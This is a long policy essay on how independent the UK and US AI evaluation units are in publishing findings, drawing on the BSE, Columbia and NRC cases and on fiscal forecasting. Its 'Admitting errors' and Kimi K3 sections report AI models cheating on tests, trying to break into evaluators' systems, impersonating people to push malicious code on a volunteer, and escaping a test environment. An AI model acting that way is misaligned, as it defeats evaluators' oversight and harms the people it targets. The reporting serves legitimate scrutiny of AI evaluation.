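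Much of the rest stays private. Developers get the details of weaknesses, and ministers get advice. In 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, promised to update both Houses of Parliament himself on AISI's work. Members therefore depend partly on the account of the minister who directs the unit.

The closest AISI has to a written publication policy is its 2024 statement that it would publish "a select portion" of its results. It doesn't appear to have published selection criteria, a deadline, or the name of the person who decides. The statement is too vague for anyone to accuse AISI of breaking it, or for AISI to cite when resisting pressure from a minister.

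British ministers have had good reasons to let AISI publish its findings. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) quotes Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, as saying that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from AISI after the Mythos evaluation. The government gained credit from that alarming finding about a foreign company's product. AISI's willingness to publish has not been publicly tested by a finding that would embarrass the government, such as a serious flaw in the assistant that Anthropic is helping to build for the government's website.

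### The letter to the prime minister

The letter of 29 November 2026 was an unusual one for civil servants to make public. In it, De Zoete and Burnikell told Burnham that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they remained "highly uncertain" about this. They also wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times.

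Burnham quoted the conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day, including the words about uncertainty. A minister who wanted a stronger headline could easily have left those words out.

Burnham's request that AISI publish the letter is poor evidence that AISI is free to publish. The letter is dated Sunday, the day before he was due before the committee. According to 10 Downing Street, he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on Saturday, so he probably knew the substance already, and the directors may well have written with publication in mind. The letter also supported the international agreement on AI and the new cabinet committee that he wanted to announce on Monday. It shows that AISI can warn the public when the prime minister agrees, but it is still unknown what would happen to a letter criticising his policy.

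### A worked example

A variation on the earlier example shows how much suppression matters to people who hear nothing. As before, 20% of new models have a serious fault and the unit's tests never raise a false alarm, but they now catch 80% of the faults. Out of 100 models, 20 are faulty and the unit finds 16.

| Findings published | Models with no warning | Faulty models among them | Chance that a model with no warning is faulty |
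|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 84 | 4 | 4.8% |
| 8 of 16 | 92 | 12 | 13% |
| None | 100 | 20 | 20% |

In general, if the unit publishes a share *p* of its findings, the chance is:

0.2 × (1 − 0.8*p*) ÷ (1 − 0.16*p*)

When *p* is zero, the public knows no more than if the unit had never tested anything.

Outsiders rarely know *p*. Someone who thinks the unit is equally likely to publish everything or nothing should put the chance of a fault at 13%, the same as if they knew it suppressed half its findings. This doubt removes most of the reassurance that silence would otherwise give, even if the unit publishes every finding. The same calculation applies to selective publication. If a unit published everything it found about Chinese models and nothing about American ones, the chance of a fault when it reported none would be 4.8% for a Chinese model and 20% for an American one.

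Private reporting can still make the models safer. If developers repaired all 16 faults before release, only 4% of models would be released with a fault, even if the unit published nothing. If they repaired half, 12% would. This is the best argument for telling developers first, and AISI's record of finding vulnerabilities suggests that the benefit is real. But the public can't know which rate applies unless somebody reports what the developers repaired.

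### Hazardous details and plain conclusions

Some findings should stay secret for a time. A full report on a model's hacking ability might contain a working attack, and one on its knowledge of biology might help someone make a weapon. Even the name of the model with the weakest safeguards is useful to a criminal until the developer fixes them. Publishing the test questions would also spoil them for later tests.

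These reasons apply to prompts, attack code, test questions and recent unrepaired flaws, but seldom to a sentence such as "the safeguards failed in six hours". CAISI's reports on Chinese models support this. For example, CAISI said publicly that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop attacks, although anyone can download the model and nobody can recall the copies. It did not publish instructions for reproducing the result. If publishing that conclusion was safe, publishing a similar one about an American model that its developer can still fix should usually be safe too.

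It is harder to decide whether to publish findings on unreleased American models. These models are more capable, and a developer may not share its next one if the press reports bad results for a product it hasn't announced. But that concern is about access and commercial secrets, and officials who withhold findings because of it should not give national security as the reason.

A unit can publish its conclusions without causing harm in several ways. Software researchers often tell a company about a flaw privately and publish after a fixed period, commonly 90 days, whether or not the company has fixed it. This gives the company time to act without letting it block publication. In 2025, CAISI followed a similar process without a deadline. It found that attackers could hijack OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, and both organisations then described the work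 publicly. A unit can also publish a short summary and keep the technical report classified, or at least publish the names of the models it has tested.

Legislators can read the part that is kept secret from the public. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, sees classified material and publishes reports with asterisks to show readers where it has removed something. The prime minister must clear each report before publication, so even a leader who can't change a report may be able to choose when voters see it. The committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference on 17 October 2019, and he cleared it on 13 December, the day after a general election. The committee published it in July 2020.

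### Release rules for official statistics

Governments have already had to solve this problem for economic figures. Ministers would gain from delaying bad news about jobs and prices until after an election or a budget.

Under Britain's Code of Practice for Statistics, professional statisticians decide what a release contains and when it appears. They announce the date at least four weeks ahead and usually publish at 9.30 in the morning. Under a 2008 rule, ministers and officials can see most British government figures no more than 24 hours before release, and the statisticians must publish a list of those who get them early. In July 2017 the Office for National Statistics ended routine early access to its own figures. Alexander Kurov, Alessio Sancetta and Marketa Halova Wolfe later found, in *Drift Begone!*, that markets had tended to move in the right direction shortly before British figures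 came out and that this stopped when early access ended, which suggests that somebody had been leaking the numbers or trading on them.

American presidents still see the main economic figures the evening before their release. A 1985 directive barred executive branch officials from commenting on them publicly until an hour after release. On 1 June 2018, 69 minutes before the jobs report came out, Trump tweeted that he was "looking forward" to it, and traders correctly took this as a hint that the numbers were good. The directive didn't prevent the leak, but because it was public, everyone knew which rule he had broken.

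A fixed schedule can't force a government to keep collecting figures. In September 2025 the US agriculture department cancelled the annual hunger report it had produced since the 1990s, but it could not do so quietly because researchers were expecting the next one. CAISI's reports on American models lapsed without any such notice.

AI evaluations don't fit a monthly calendar, since companies decide when to launch their models. A unit could instead promise a report within a set number of days after each launch, or a list of tested models every quarter. Developers would also need a longer preview than ministers get of unemployment figures, because they may need time to fix something. The division of labour transfers most easily, with the people who produce the result deciding how to word it and a rule made in advance setting the publication date.

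### The BSE inquiry

Britain's handling of BSE, or mad cow disease, shows the danger of officials managing scientific findings to keep the public calm. Government vets identified the new brain disease in cattle in November 1986. For the first half of 1987, the State Veterinary Service restricted what its staff could tell outsiders, partly from concern about exports. A public inquiry led by a senior judge, Lord Phillips, concluded in 2000 that the restriction had made it harder to learn how far BSE had spread, because vets who had not heard of the disease could not report cases of it.

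In 1989 a working party led by the zoologist Richard Southwood judged that the risk to people from BSE (mad cow disease) was remote. This was reasonable at the time, because people had eaten sheep with a similar disease for centuries without apparent harm. But the working party also warned that the implications would be extremely serious if it was wrong. Officials and ministers repeated the judgment for years and mostly left out the warning. In May 1990, after a cat had died of a similar disease, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of the cameras.

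On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that BSE had probably passed to humans. The human form has since killed 178 people in Britain. The Phillips inquiry found that the government had not lied, because ministers and officials believed what they said, but that their campaign of reassurance had been a mistake. After the announcement, people felt betrayed and stopped believing official statements about other risks too.

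The 1987 restriction is the closer parallel to CAISI. Officials could defend each month of silence because the science was uncertain and publicity would have hurt farmers, but people who might have added to the evidence did not know to look for it. An AI unit that keeps a finding secret may lose help from university researchers and security teams in the same way. The loss of Southwood's warning is more relevant to AISI, whose scientists also depend on politicians to repeat their doubts along with their conclusions. Burnham did so in November 2026, when the uncertain conclusion was alarming. Ministers in the BSE years had less to gain from repeating the caveat, because it weakened a reassuring conclusion.

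Phillips recommended that the government admit uncertainty and publish both the advice of its scientific committees and the reasoning behind it. Parliament had already created the Food Standards Agency, partly in response to BSE. The Food Standards Act 1999 lets the agency publish its advice to ministers without their permission, provided it first considers any need for confidentiality. AISI's directors have no right to publish their advice to ministers in this way.

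## Internal culture and dissent

A finding can be weakened long before a minister or a company sees it. The people who write a report choose between "failed" and "showed limitations", decide which result goes in the summary, and judge whether to run one more test before raising an alarm. Each choice may be small and defensible, but if four people review a draft in turn and each has a 10% chance of removing any given warning, about a third of the warnings would be lost (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%).

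Reviewers may do this because they can guess what a minister wants, or because they need the developer's goodwill to get access to its next model. In those cases they are probably at least partly aware of it. The problem is harder to notice from inside when testers share the developer's assumptions, or have seen so many warnings that another one looks normal.

### Cultural capture

American bank regulators often sided with the banks in the years before the 2008 crisis, for reasons other than bribery. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the law professor James Kwak (2014) proposed that the banks had shaped what the regulators believed. He called this cultural capture because it works through shared, mostly unstated assumptions about the world and can lead to the same industry-friendly decisions as ordinary regulatory capture.

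Kwak wrote that regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social circle. His evidence includes experiments in which people gave more money to members of their own arbitrarily assigned group, and players labelled "stars" got better offers even though the label was effectively random. He also describes a visit to a large bank by staff of the new consumer protection bureau. An employee of another bank regulator told a bank executive "No, I'm one of you" when the executive introduced himself, thinking the employee was from the bureau.

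For example, a tester in an AI unit might find a way round a model's safeguards. An engineer at the developer, whom the tester knows and respects, says that real criminals would never bother with such an elaborate method. The tester finds this plausible, perhaps because both learned the trade at the same company, and the report calls the weakness "of limited practical concern". Nobody has lied or asked for a favour, and the engineer may be right, but the tester has accepted the argument more readily than if it had come from a stranger.

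The theory's main weakness is that it is very hard to test. Kwak admits that it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, since people have several reasons for what they believe. He conceded this again in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (Kwak, 2016), in response to critics who asked how anyone could show that cultural capture happens.

Shared assumptions could also lead an AI unit to overstate a danger. Kwak contrasts the bank regulators with the US Environmental Protection Agency, which attracts people who already want to protect the environment. Many of AISI's staff took large pay cuts to work on AI risks, so they may identify more with people who worry about AI than with the companies.

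### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which killed seven astronauts in January 1986. Hot gas had escaped through a booster joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had seen damaged O-rings on earlier flights, and each time they looked for the cause and made a repair. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how NASA came to see the damage as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept returning.

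Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Engineers find something that should not happen, analyse it, and formally accept it. When nothing goes wrong, they judge the next case against the damage they have already accepted, so the limit shifts gradually without anyone deciding to make a large change. Vaughan had expected to find managers breaking rules, but told Times Higher Education that their actions were "completely consistent with NASA rules". A unit can therefore come to accept greater risks even while following all its procedures.

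Suppose a model answers 5% of dangerous requests, and each new model answers 1.5 times as many as the one before. Every report could truthfully describe the increase as moderate, even though the sixth model would answer 38%. A unit would notice the problem much sooner if it compared each model with a limit fixed in advance.

This could easily happen at AISI because it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to the New York Times report in The Indian Express. When every model fails, describing a new one as "comparable with other models" can start to sound reassuring. But AISI does not seem to have become complacent, judging by its directors' warning to the Prime Minister in November 2026.

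### The culture of AISI and CAISI

The AI Security Institute says it designed itself "like a startup in the government", to combine the government's authority with the speed of a private company. This probably helped it publish its Mythos results within a week. In a young, informal organisation, staff may also find it easier to tell the boss that a conclusion is wrong. But informality protects a junior researcher only while the boss is willing to listen, and start-ups often lack written grievance procedures.

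Below the most senior posts, AISI pays up to £145,000 a year, and many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Some described the job to the New York Times as a "tour of duty", which suggests that they don't expect to stay. Ministers have little hold over people who could earn several times as much elsewhere, so such staff may find it easier to refuse an improper request. But the prospect of those higher salaries gives AI companies more influence over them. Short stays also mean that fewer people remember what a unit considered alarming three years earlier, so its standards can drift more easily.

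AISI lists its "close collaborations" with AI companies among its resources, because they give it privileged access to how the companies develop models. Staff who see those relationships as an asset have a reason to avoid straining them.

A recruitment page and a journalist's visit are poor evidence of how AISI settles an argument between a tester and a director, and both rely on people AISI chose to put forward. CAISI's culture is harder still to judge. The threatened layoffs of 2025 and the changes of director since then gave its staff reasons to be careful, but they don't show that anyone has softened a finding.

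### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, shows how an organisation may respond when a minister can't give it orders but can influence its funding. It is a research charity, not an assessment unit. Its trustees run it, and ministers appoint neither its chair nor its chief executive. In 2024 the government awarded it £100 million over five years.

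In July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to Douglas Gurr, chair of the Alan Turing Institute. Kyle wanted defence, national security and "sovereign" British capabilities at the core of the institute's work, and suggested changing its leadership to match. The BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* reported that further government investment would depend on the institute delivering this vision. Kyle said the institute should keep the money it needed for reform, but that the government might review its longer-term funding the next year.

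In August, staff at the Turing Institute sent an anonymous complaint to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities. They withheld their names because of what they called a "well-founded fear of retaliation", according to the BBC's *Staff fear UK's Turing AI Institute at risk of collapse*. They warned that the institute could collapse if the government withdrew the £100 million in funding. They also accused its leaders of misusing public funds and overseeing a culture of "fear and defensiveness", and said they had already raised these concerns internally without result. The institute said it had not been notified of a complaint.

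The complaint warrants caution. The institute was cutting dozens of jobs, and a commentator in UnHerd attributed the criticism to staff who had lost their projects. Charity Times' *Charity Commission considers complaint from Alan Turing Institute whistleblowers* reported that an independent investigation of an earlier complaint, made to the public research funder UKRI, had found no concerns. But 93 employees had signed a letter of no confidence in the leadership at the end of 2024, so the discontent extended beyond a few people.

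The UnHerd commentator also predicted a stalemate. Ministers had no direct power over the institute, its main funder was determined not to seem responsive to political pressure, and its leaders had told staff they did not plan to change its focus. But on 15 August, Gurr and the chief executive, Jean Innes, agreed to "step up" defence work and called it "our duty" (Times Higher Education, *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure*, 2025). They said work on health and the environment would continue where it served the government's missions and the interests of other funders. The Stack reported they had also set up a working group with government officials.

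By the time Innes announced her resignation in September, the Charity Commission had opened a regulatory compliance case, a less serious step than a statutory inquiry, according to Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025). Leaders allegedly told staff at a meeting that ministers were not interested in digital society and policy (Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*). If the account is accurate, they were using ministers' interests to decide which research to keep.

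Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* counted 78 projects that the institute had closed, completed or spun out by that autumn. Kyle's letter was not responsible for all of them, because in April, three months before he wrote it, the chief scientist had said that only 22 of 104 projects would continue, which implied that 82 would end. The letter more likely influenced how the institute spent the money it saved.

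The funder later added to the pressure for defence work. In 2026, UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* judged the institute's value for money and strategic alignment "not yet satisfactory". The reviewers recommended that the institute adopt a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence, and that it reinstate external scientific advice and scrutiny. By 30 November a further review had found "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026).

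Because the institute was legally independent, Kyle had to ask for the change in a letter, so the public learned of it and staff could object. But the trustees agreed to it within about six weeks. If Kyle had kept his promise to make AISI an arm's-length body but left its budget to ministers, one of his successors could have sent it a similar letter. The case concerns the choice of research topics, though, and there is no sign that anyone at the institute changed a result.

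### The Columbia investigation

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and made a hole in the left wing. Foam strikes violated the shuttle's design requirements, and engineers had originally considered them dangerous. But foam had come off the same part of the tank on about 10% of the flights for which there were usable pictures. After a large piece came off in October 2002, managers gave the problem a lower status than earlier cases.

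NASA managers also had a deadline, because the agency had promised to complete the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004. They received a screen saver that counted down to the date. Treating the October foam loss as a serious anomaly could have delayed the next flights.

During Columbia's last flight, engineers who had seen the foam strike on film wanted satellite photographs of the wing. One, Rodney Rocha, wrote to colleagues that without better information the analysis could give answers "ranging from acceptable to not acceptable to horrible". The manager in charge, Linda Ham, decided not to seek the pictures. The Seattle Times' *NASA vows to change its culture of silence* (2003) reported that Rocha then drafted a protest but never sent it. He later told investigators he didn't want to jump the chain of command. The investigators counted three separate requests for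 images and at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage, according to the text published by Spaceflight Now.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) blamed NASA's culture and organisation as much as the foam that struck the shuttle. NASA told the investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, but the investigators found that its safety staff had mostly stayed silent. Those staff got most of their money from the shuttle programme they were supposed to check. Congress's auditors had warned about this arrangement in 1990, and NASA had not fixed it. The investigators also concluded that NASA had come to accept foam strikes as normal, as it once had O-ring damage. That conclusion is not quite independent support for Diane Vaughan's theory of how organisations come to accept such risks, because she largely wrote the chapter containing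 it, as NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended a separate technical authority with the sole power to waive technical standards and to decide what counts as an anomaly. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. NASA placed such an authority under its chief engineer, and a review group judged that this met the recommendation's intent, according to SpaceRef.

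In 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed the second shuttle launch after the Columbia accident because of the remaining foam risk. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and the shuttle returned safely. Their objection did not stop the flight, but this time it reached the person making the decision, and the public knew about it.

AISI and CAISI also work to someone else's timetable, because the developer sets the release date. A tester who finds something odd two days before a release and asks for another week is in a position much like Rocha's. It would help if the person who decides on that request were not also responsible for keeping the developer happy.

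### Formal dissent at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has given its staff formal ways to disagree since the 1980s. They can take a concern to any manager under an open-door policy. Someone who works on a draft document and disagrees with it can file a "non-concurrence", which requires a written response. Someone who objects to an established position can file a "differing professional opinion". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin' at the NRC* explains that staff can also file a differing professional opinion if the response to a non-concurrence does not satisfy them.

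At the NRC, a panel that took no part in the original decision examines an employee's differing opinion. The employee can propose candidates for one of the panel's seats. A senior manager then makes a decision, which the employee can appeal. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that the plant should not run until its owner had shown that it could withstand an earthquake on nearby faults. The NRC rejected his opinion in 2014 and later rejected his appeal, but it had to give its reasons in writing.

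NRC staff have good reason to hesitate before using the procedure. The table shows results from a 2013 survey of people who had filed formal objections and a 2015 survey of all staff. The 2013 results come from Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014), and the 2015 results come from the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*.

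| Who answered | Response | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People who had filed objections, 2013 | Received a poor performance review afterwards | About 75% |
| | Felt excluded from work activities | 63% |
| | Thought they had lost a promotion | 25% |
| | Reported verbal abuse | 25% |
| | Felt that managers had fully considered their views | 32% |
| All staff, 2015 | Said it was safe to speak up | 77% |
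| | Could raise any concern without fear of retaliation | 68% |
| | Had heard of a bad reaction to a differing view in the past year | 20% |

The first group of figures needs careful reading because few people file objections, those with a grievance may be more likely to answer a survey, and some may already have been in conflict with their managers. But the NRC's inspector general confirmed several of the complaints about performance reviews. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, also reports in *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* that only 15% of NRC staff would use the differing-opinion procedure to raise a safety concern. It adds that the NRC has intervened at power plants where a smaller share of workers feared retaliation than at the NRC itself.

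These surveys measure how the NRC treated dissenters, not how often the dissenters were right, so they can't show whether the procedure made any reactor safer. The procedure's problems have lasted. In 2019 the NRC was still considering how staff should report retaliation, and in June 2025 former commissioners, managers and staff met to discuss improvements to the process, among other things (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2025). A written right to dissent evidently doesn't stop a manager from marking down the person who uses it, but it does leave a record, which would have been useful in Rocha's case.

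### Whistleblowing from AISI and CAISI

Staff of the two AI units can use the general laws that protect whistleblowers in government.

| | AISI staff | CAISI staff |
|---|---|---|
| Official route | Managers, then the independent Civil Service Commission | Commerce Department's inspector general, the Office of Special Counsel, or Congress |
| Main protection | Employment Rights Act 1996 | Whistleblower Protection Act 1989 |
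| Suppressed research | Protected if it hides a danger, a crime or another listed wrong | Named in the law since 2012, if it would cause a danger, gross mismanagement or another listed wrong |
| Going to the press | Protected only under strict conditions | Generally protected if the law doesn't forbid the disclosure and the material is unclassified |
| Secret material | Damaging disclosure is a crime, with no public-interest defence | Protected only through approved official channels |

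As written, American law protects whistleblowers better. It covers employees on probation, and a CAISI researcher who believed an official was hiding a serious danger could tell a journalist about an unclassified test. An AISI researcher would first have to show, for example, that managers had already ignored the warning or were likely to conceal the evidence. But the British civil service code forbids officials to "ignore inconvenient facts" when giving advice, so a tester whose manager asked for a bad result to be removed could complain within government that this broke the code.

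Enforcement is the weak point in both countries. Josie Stewart, a British official, lost her job after telling the BBC about failures in the 2021 evacuation of Afghanistan. An employment tribunal did not rule her dismissal unfair until February 2025. In America, President Trump dismissed the head of the Office of Special Counsel that month, and for part of the year the board that decides whistleblowers' cases had too few members to rule on appeals.

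The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has faced complaints about scientific integrity before. In September 2019 Trump wrongly said that a hurricane threatened Alabama, and the local weather office corrected him. The department's National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration then publicly rebuked the office. After complaints from scientists and others, an outside panel found that the agency's acting head, Neil Jacobs, had broken its policy on scientific integrity. He kept his post, and in 2025 the Senate confirmed him as the agency's permanent head. That outcome might not encourage CAISI employees to make similar complaints.

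Whistleblowing laws are also poorly suited to ordinary scientific disagreement. A tester who thinks a report should rate a risk "high" instead of "moderate" usually has no crime or cover-up to report. The NRC's procedure suits that case better, since the employee only has to disagree. A small unit would find it harder to protect dissenters' identities, though. When the NRC released its study of reprisals, it blacked out the dissenters' answers because so few people had taken part that readers might have identified them. The NRC has thousands of employees. AISI has far fewer, and only a few of them work on any one test.

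## How outsiders can check the findings

If outsiders can check a result themselves, they do not need to trust the unit to believe it. To repeat an AI test, they need the model, the tasks, the software that connects the two, the settings and the scoring rule, but they rarely get all five.

### Open software and published methods

AISI has done the most to supply the software. In spring 2024 it released Inspect, a free framework for testing language models. A test in Inspect has a dataset of tasks and expected answers, a "solver" that gives each task to the model and may let it use tools, and a "scorer" that grades the outcome. Inspect logs every message and action, so someone who doubts a score can read the log, change one setting and run the test again. AISI says it later added dozens of ready-made tests and, in June 2026, parts of its other research software.

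Outsiders can check only some of AISI's results, even though its Inspect software is open. Anyone with enough computing power can run an Inspect test on a downloadable model such as GLM-5.2. But AISI keeps many tasks private so that developers can't train on them. Outsiders also can't get unreleased models, so they couldn't repeat AISI's test of Mythos before the model was released.

CAISI has also released code, including an Inspect version of AgentDojo, a public test of hijacking attacks on AI agents. In early 2026 it sought public comment on its draft practices for benchmark tests (CAISI, 2026). Its recent reports are fairly easy to check because they cover Chinese models that anyone can download. The EU AI Office does not appear to have published results for any named model, so outsiders have none to reproduce.

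Published analysis also lets people check what politicians say about it. In April 2026 Kendall and Jarvis told businesses that AI capabilities were doubling every four months. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that AISI's February figure, which measured the length of hacking tasks that models could complete alone, was under five months. Capabilities that double every four months grow eightfold in a year, compared with a little over fivefold if they double every five. The ministers may have included newer models, which were improving faster.

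### Joint tests by the network of institutes

An international network of AI institutes, founded in 2024, has ten members, including Britain, the United States and the EU. It dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

In the network's first joint exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean units tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages. They found that fairly small differences in method could change the results. Participants in a July 2025 exercise, including the European Commission, tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. Both exercises did more to improve methods than to check any unit's published findings.

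The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science turned some of these lessons into its first guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide covers how to choose benchmarks, keep settings and scoring comparable, and draw out a model's best performance, as well as which logs testers should keep. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a companion article in which the Canadian institute argues that evaluators should state their purpose and methods but withhold hazardous tasks and jailbreak details.

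Repeating a test provides weaker evidence when the testers share tools. Suppose two units each get a result wrong 10% of the time. If their errors have separate causes, both will be wrong together only 1% of the time. If half of each unit's errors come from software they share, the figure rises to about 5%. Members of the network also have national interests. CAISI said it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

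### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

On 23 July 2026, Britain's AISI and America's CAISI published a short report on their joint assessment of Kimi K3. Moonshot, the Chinese company that launched the model on 16 July, planned to release its weights by 27 July, which would let other researchers repeat part of the work.

The units used two hacking tests. ExploitBench, which CAISI had also used on GLM-5.2, is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Its highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The other test was the 32-step network attack that AISI had used on Mythos. UK AISI and CAISI reported these results:

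| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Higher, shown in a chart |
| Arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | Not given in the text | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Completed network attacks | 1 of 10 | Not given in the text | 6 and 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The units had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so the table compares what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could make them do.

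The units called the assessment preliminary. They ran only some of their hacking tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. The gap in code execution is much stronger evidence that Kimi K3 trailed the American models.

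The joint report did not say which unit ran which test, so readers can't tell whether either checked the other's work. But readers can compare its score of 24% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench with the 21% in CAISI's own report six days earlier. Repeated runs may explain the difference, which the joint report did not mention. NIST updated the page on 12 August without noting there what had changed.

A letter from Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP cites later tests by security researchers, who found in August that Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment and reached the open internet. The two units had not reported this.

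### Admitting errors

Even an honest tester can be wrong, because models may recognise a test and behave differently, or may cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that every model AISI checked cheated in 8 to 14% of runs. AISI's staff read the records by hand before publishing a capability result, but they may miss some cheating.

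In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, AISI admitted that it had set a model a task that a configuration error made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. AISI said the attempt did no damage and that it had since tightened its security.

Four days later, agents in another AISI test began acting against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI had again misconfigured some tasks and left internet access open, and it conceded that it had been too slow to reconsider that access as models improved.

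The two episodes show that a unit can disclose one error and still fail to prevent a similar one. But the incident report gave outsiders a lot of detail to check, including the names of the models and the number of runs. It attributed what happened to AISI's own choices as well as to the agents. GitHub, which hosts the software project, confirmed that some of the actions had broken its rules. AISI also began to audit its past tests and planned an outside review by METR, though the two were still discussing the review's scope. It published further analyses in October. The government was less open with journalists and did not make AISI's staff available for Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

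CAISI has published nothing comparable about its own mistakes, beyond conceding that its scores on one software benchmark tend to be low.

### Legislatures and audit offices

Outside researchers can check a test, but they can't demand to know which tests a unit abandoned or which reports an official held back. Legislatures and audit offices are better placed to ask for this information.

The national audit offices of Britain (NAO) and the United States (GAO) do not appear to have published studies of their countries' AI units. The NAO's *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology 2024-25* (2025) covers AI in an overview of the department that then housed AISI. The GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) looks at how federal agencies buy AI. Neither subject would lead an auditor to examine how a unit clears its findings for publication.

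British parliamentary committees have come closer to checking AISI's findings, mostly by looking at its powers. In May 2024 the Commons science committee, relying on reports in Politico, raised concerns that some developers had not given AISI models to test before release (Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*). In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights noted during a wider inquiry into AI and human rights that developers dealt with AISI voluntarily (ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

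The fullest review came in November 2026 from the Commons committee that Liam Byrne chairs. It heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them, and that outside evaluators have no guaranteed access. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that the committee praised AISI's expertise but found that its work depended on companies' cooperation and its ability to attract talent. The committee reviewed the country's safeguards but does not seem to have rechecked any of AISI's results.

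In America, most scrutiny of CAISI has come in letters from individual members of Congress, who can't compel an answer by themselves. A committee can issue a subpoena, but usually only if its majority agrees, and the president's party holds that majority until January.

The EU has more formal arrangements. The AI Act sets up a scientific panel of independent experts, who can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. The Act also requires the European Commission to evaluate the Office by August 2028, but the Office is part of the Commission.

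### Evidence from budget forecasts

Economists can better test whether independence improves official findings, because they can compare a forecast of growth or borrowing with the real figure a year or two later. A finance ministry has a motive to be optimistic, since higher expected growth makes a budget appear to balance without spending cuts or tax rises.

Lars Jonung and Martin Larch compared official growth forecasts in EU countries with what happened in *Improving fiscal policy in the EU* (2006). They found a significant optimistic bias in some countries, including Germany and Italy, and argued for giving the job to independent forecasters. Jeffrey Frankel used a sample of 33 countries in *Over-optimism in forecasts by official budget agencies and its implications* (2011). The average error grew with the length of the forecast:

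| Years ahead | Growth too high by | Budget balance too high by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 percentage points | 0.2% of GDP |
| 2 | 1.1 percentage points | 0.8% of GDP |
| 3 | 1.8 percentage points | 1.5% of GDP |

Frankel found that Chile's official forecasts were an exception to the general pattern of optimism. Chile's government has to use estimates of long-run growth and copper prices from panels of independent experts.

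Frankel and Jesse Schreger then studied eurozone governments, which were supposed to keep deficits below 3% of GDP. In *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone* (2013), they found that governments already over the limit were especially likely to predict a rapid improvement that did not come. The bias was smaller in countries with an independent body that produced budget forecasts. In a 2016 paper, they added that private forecasters, unlike the governments, did not tend to predict deficits just within the limit.

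Roel Beetsma, Xavier Debrun and colleagues also found, in *Independent fiscal councils* (2019), that EU countries with a fiscal council tended to have more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts. A fiscal council is an independent body that checks the government's budget plans.

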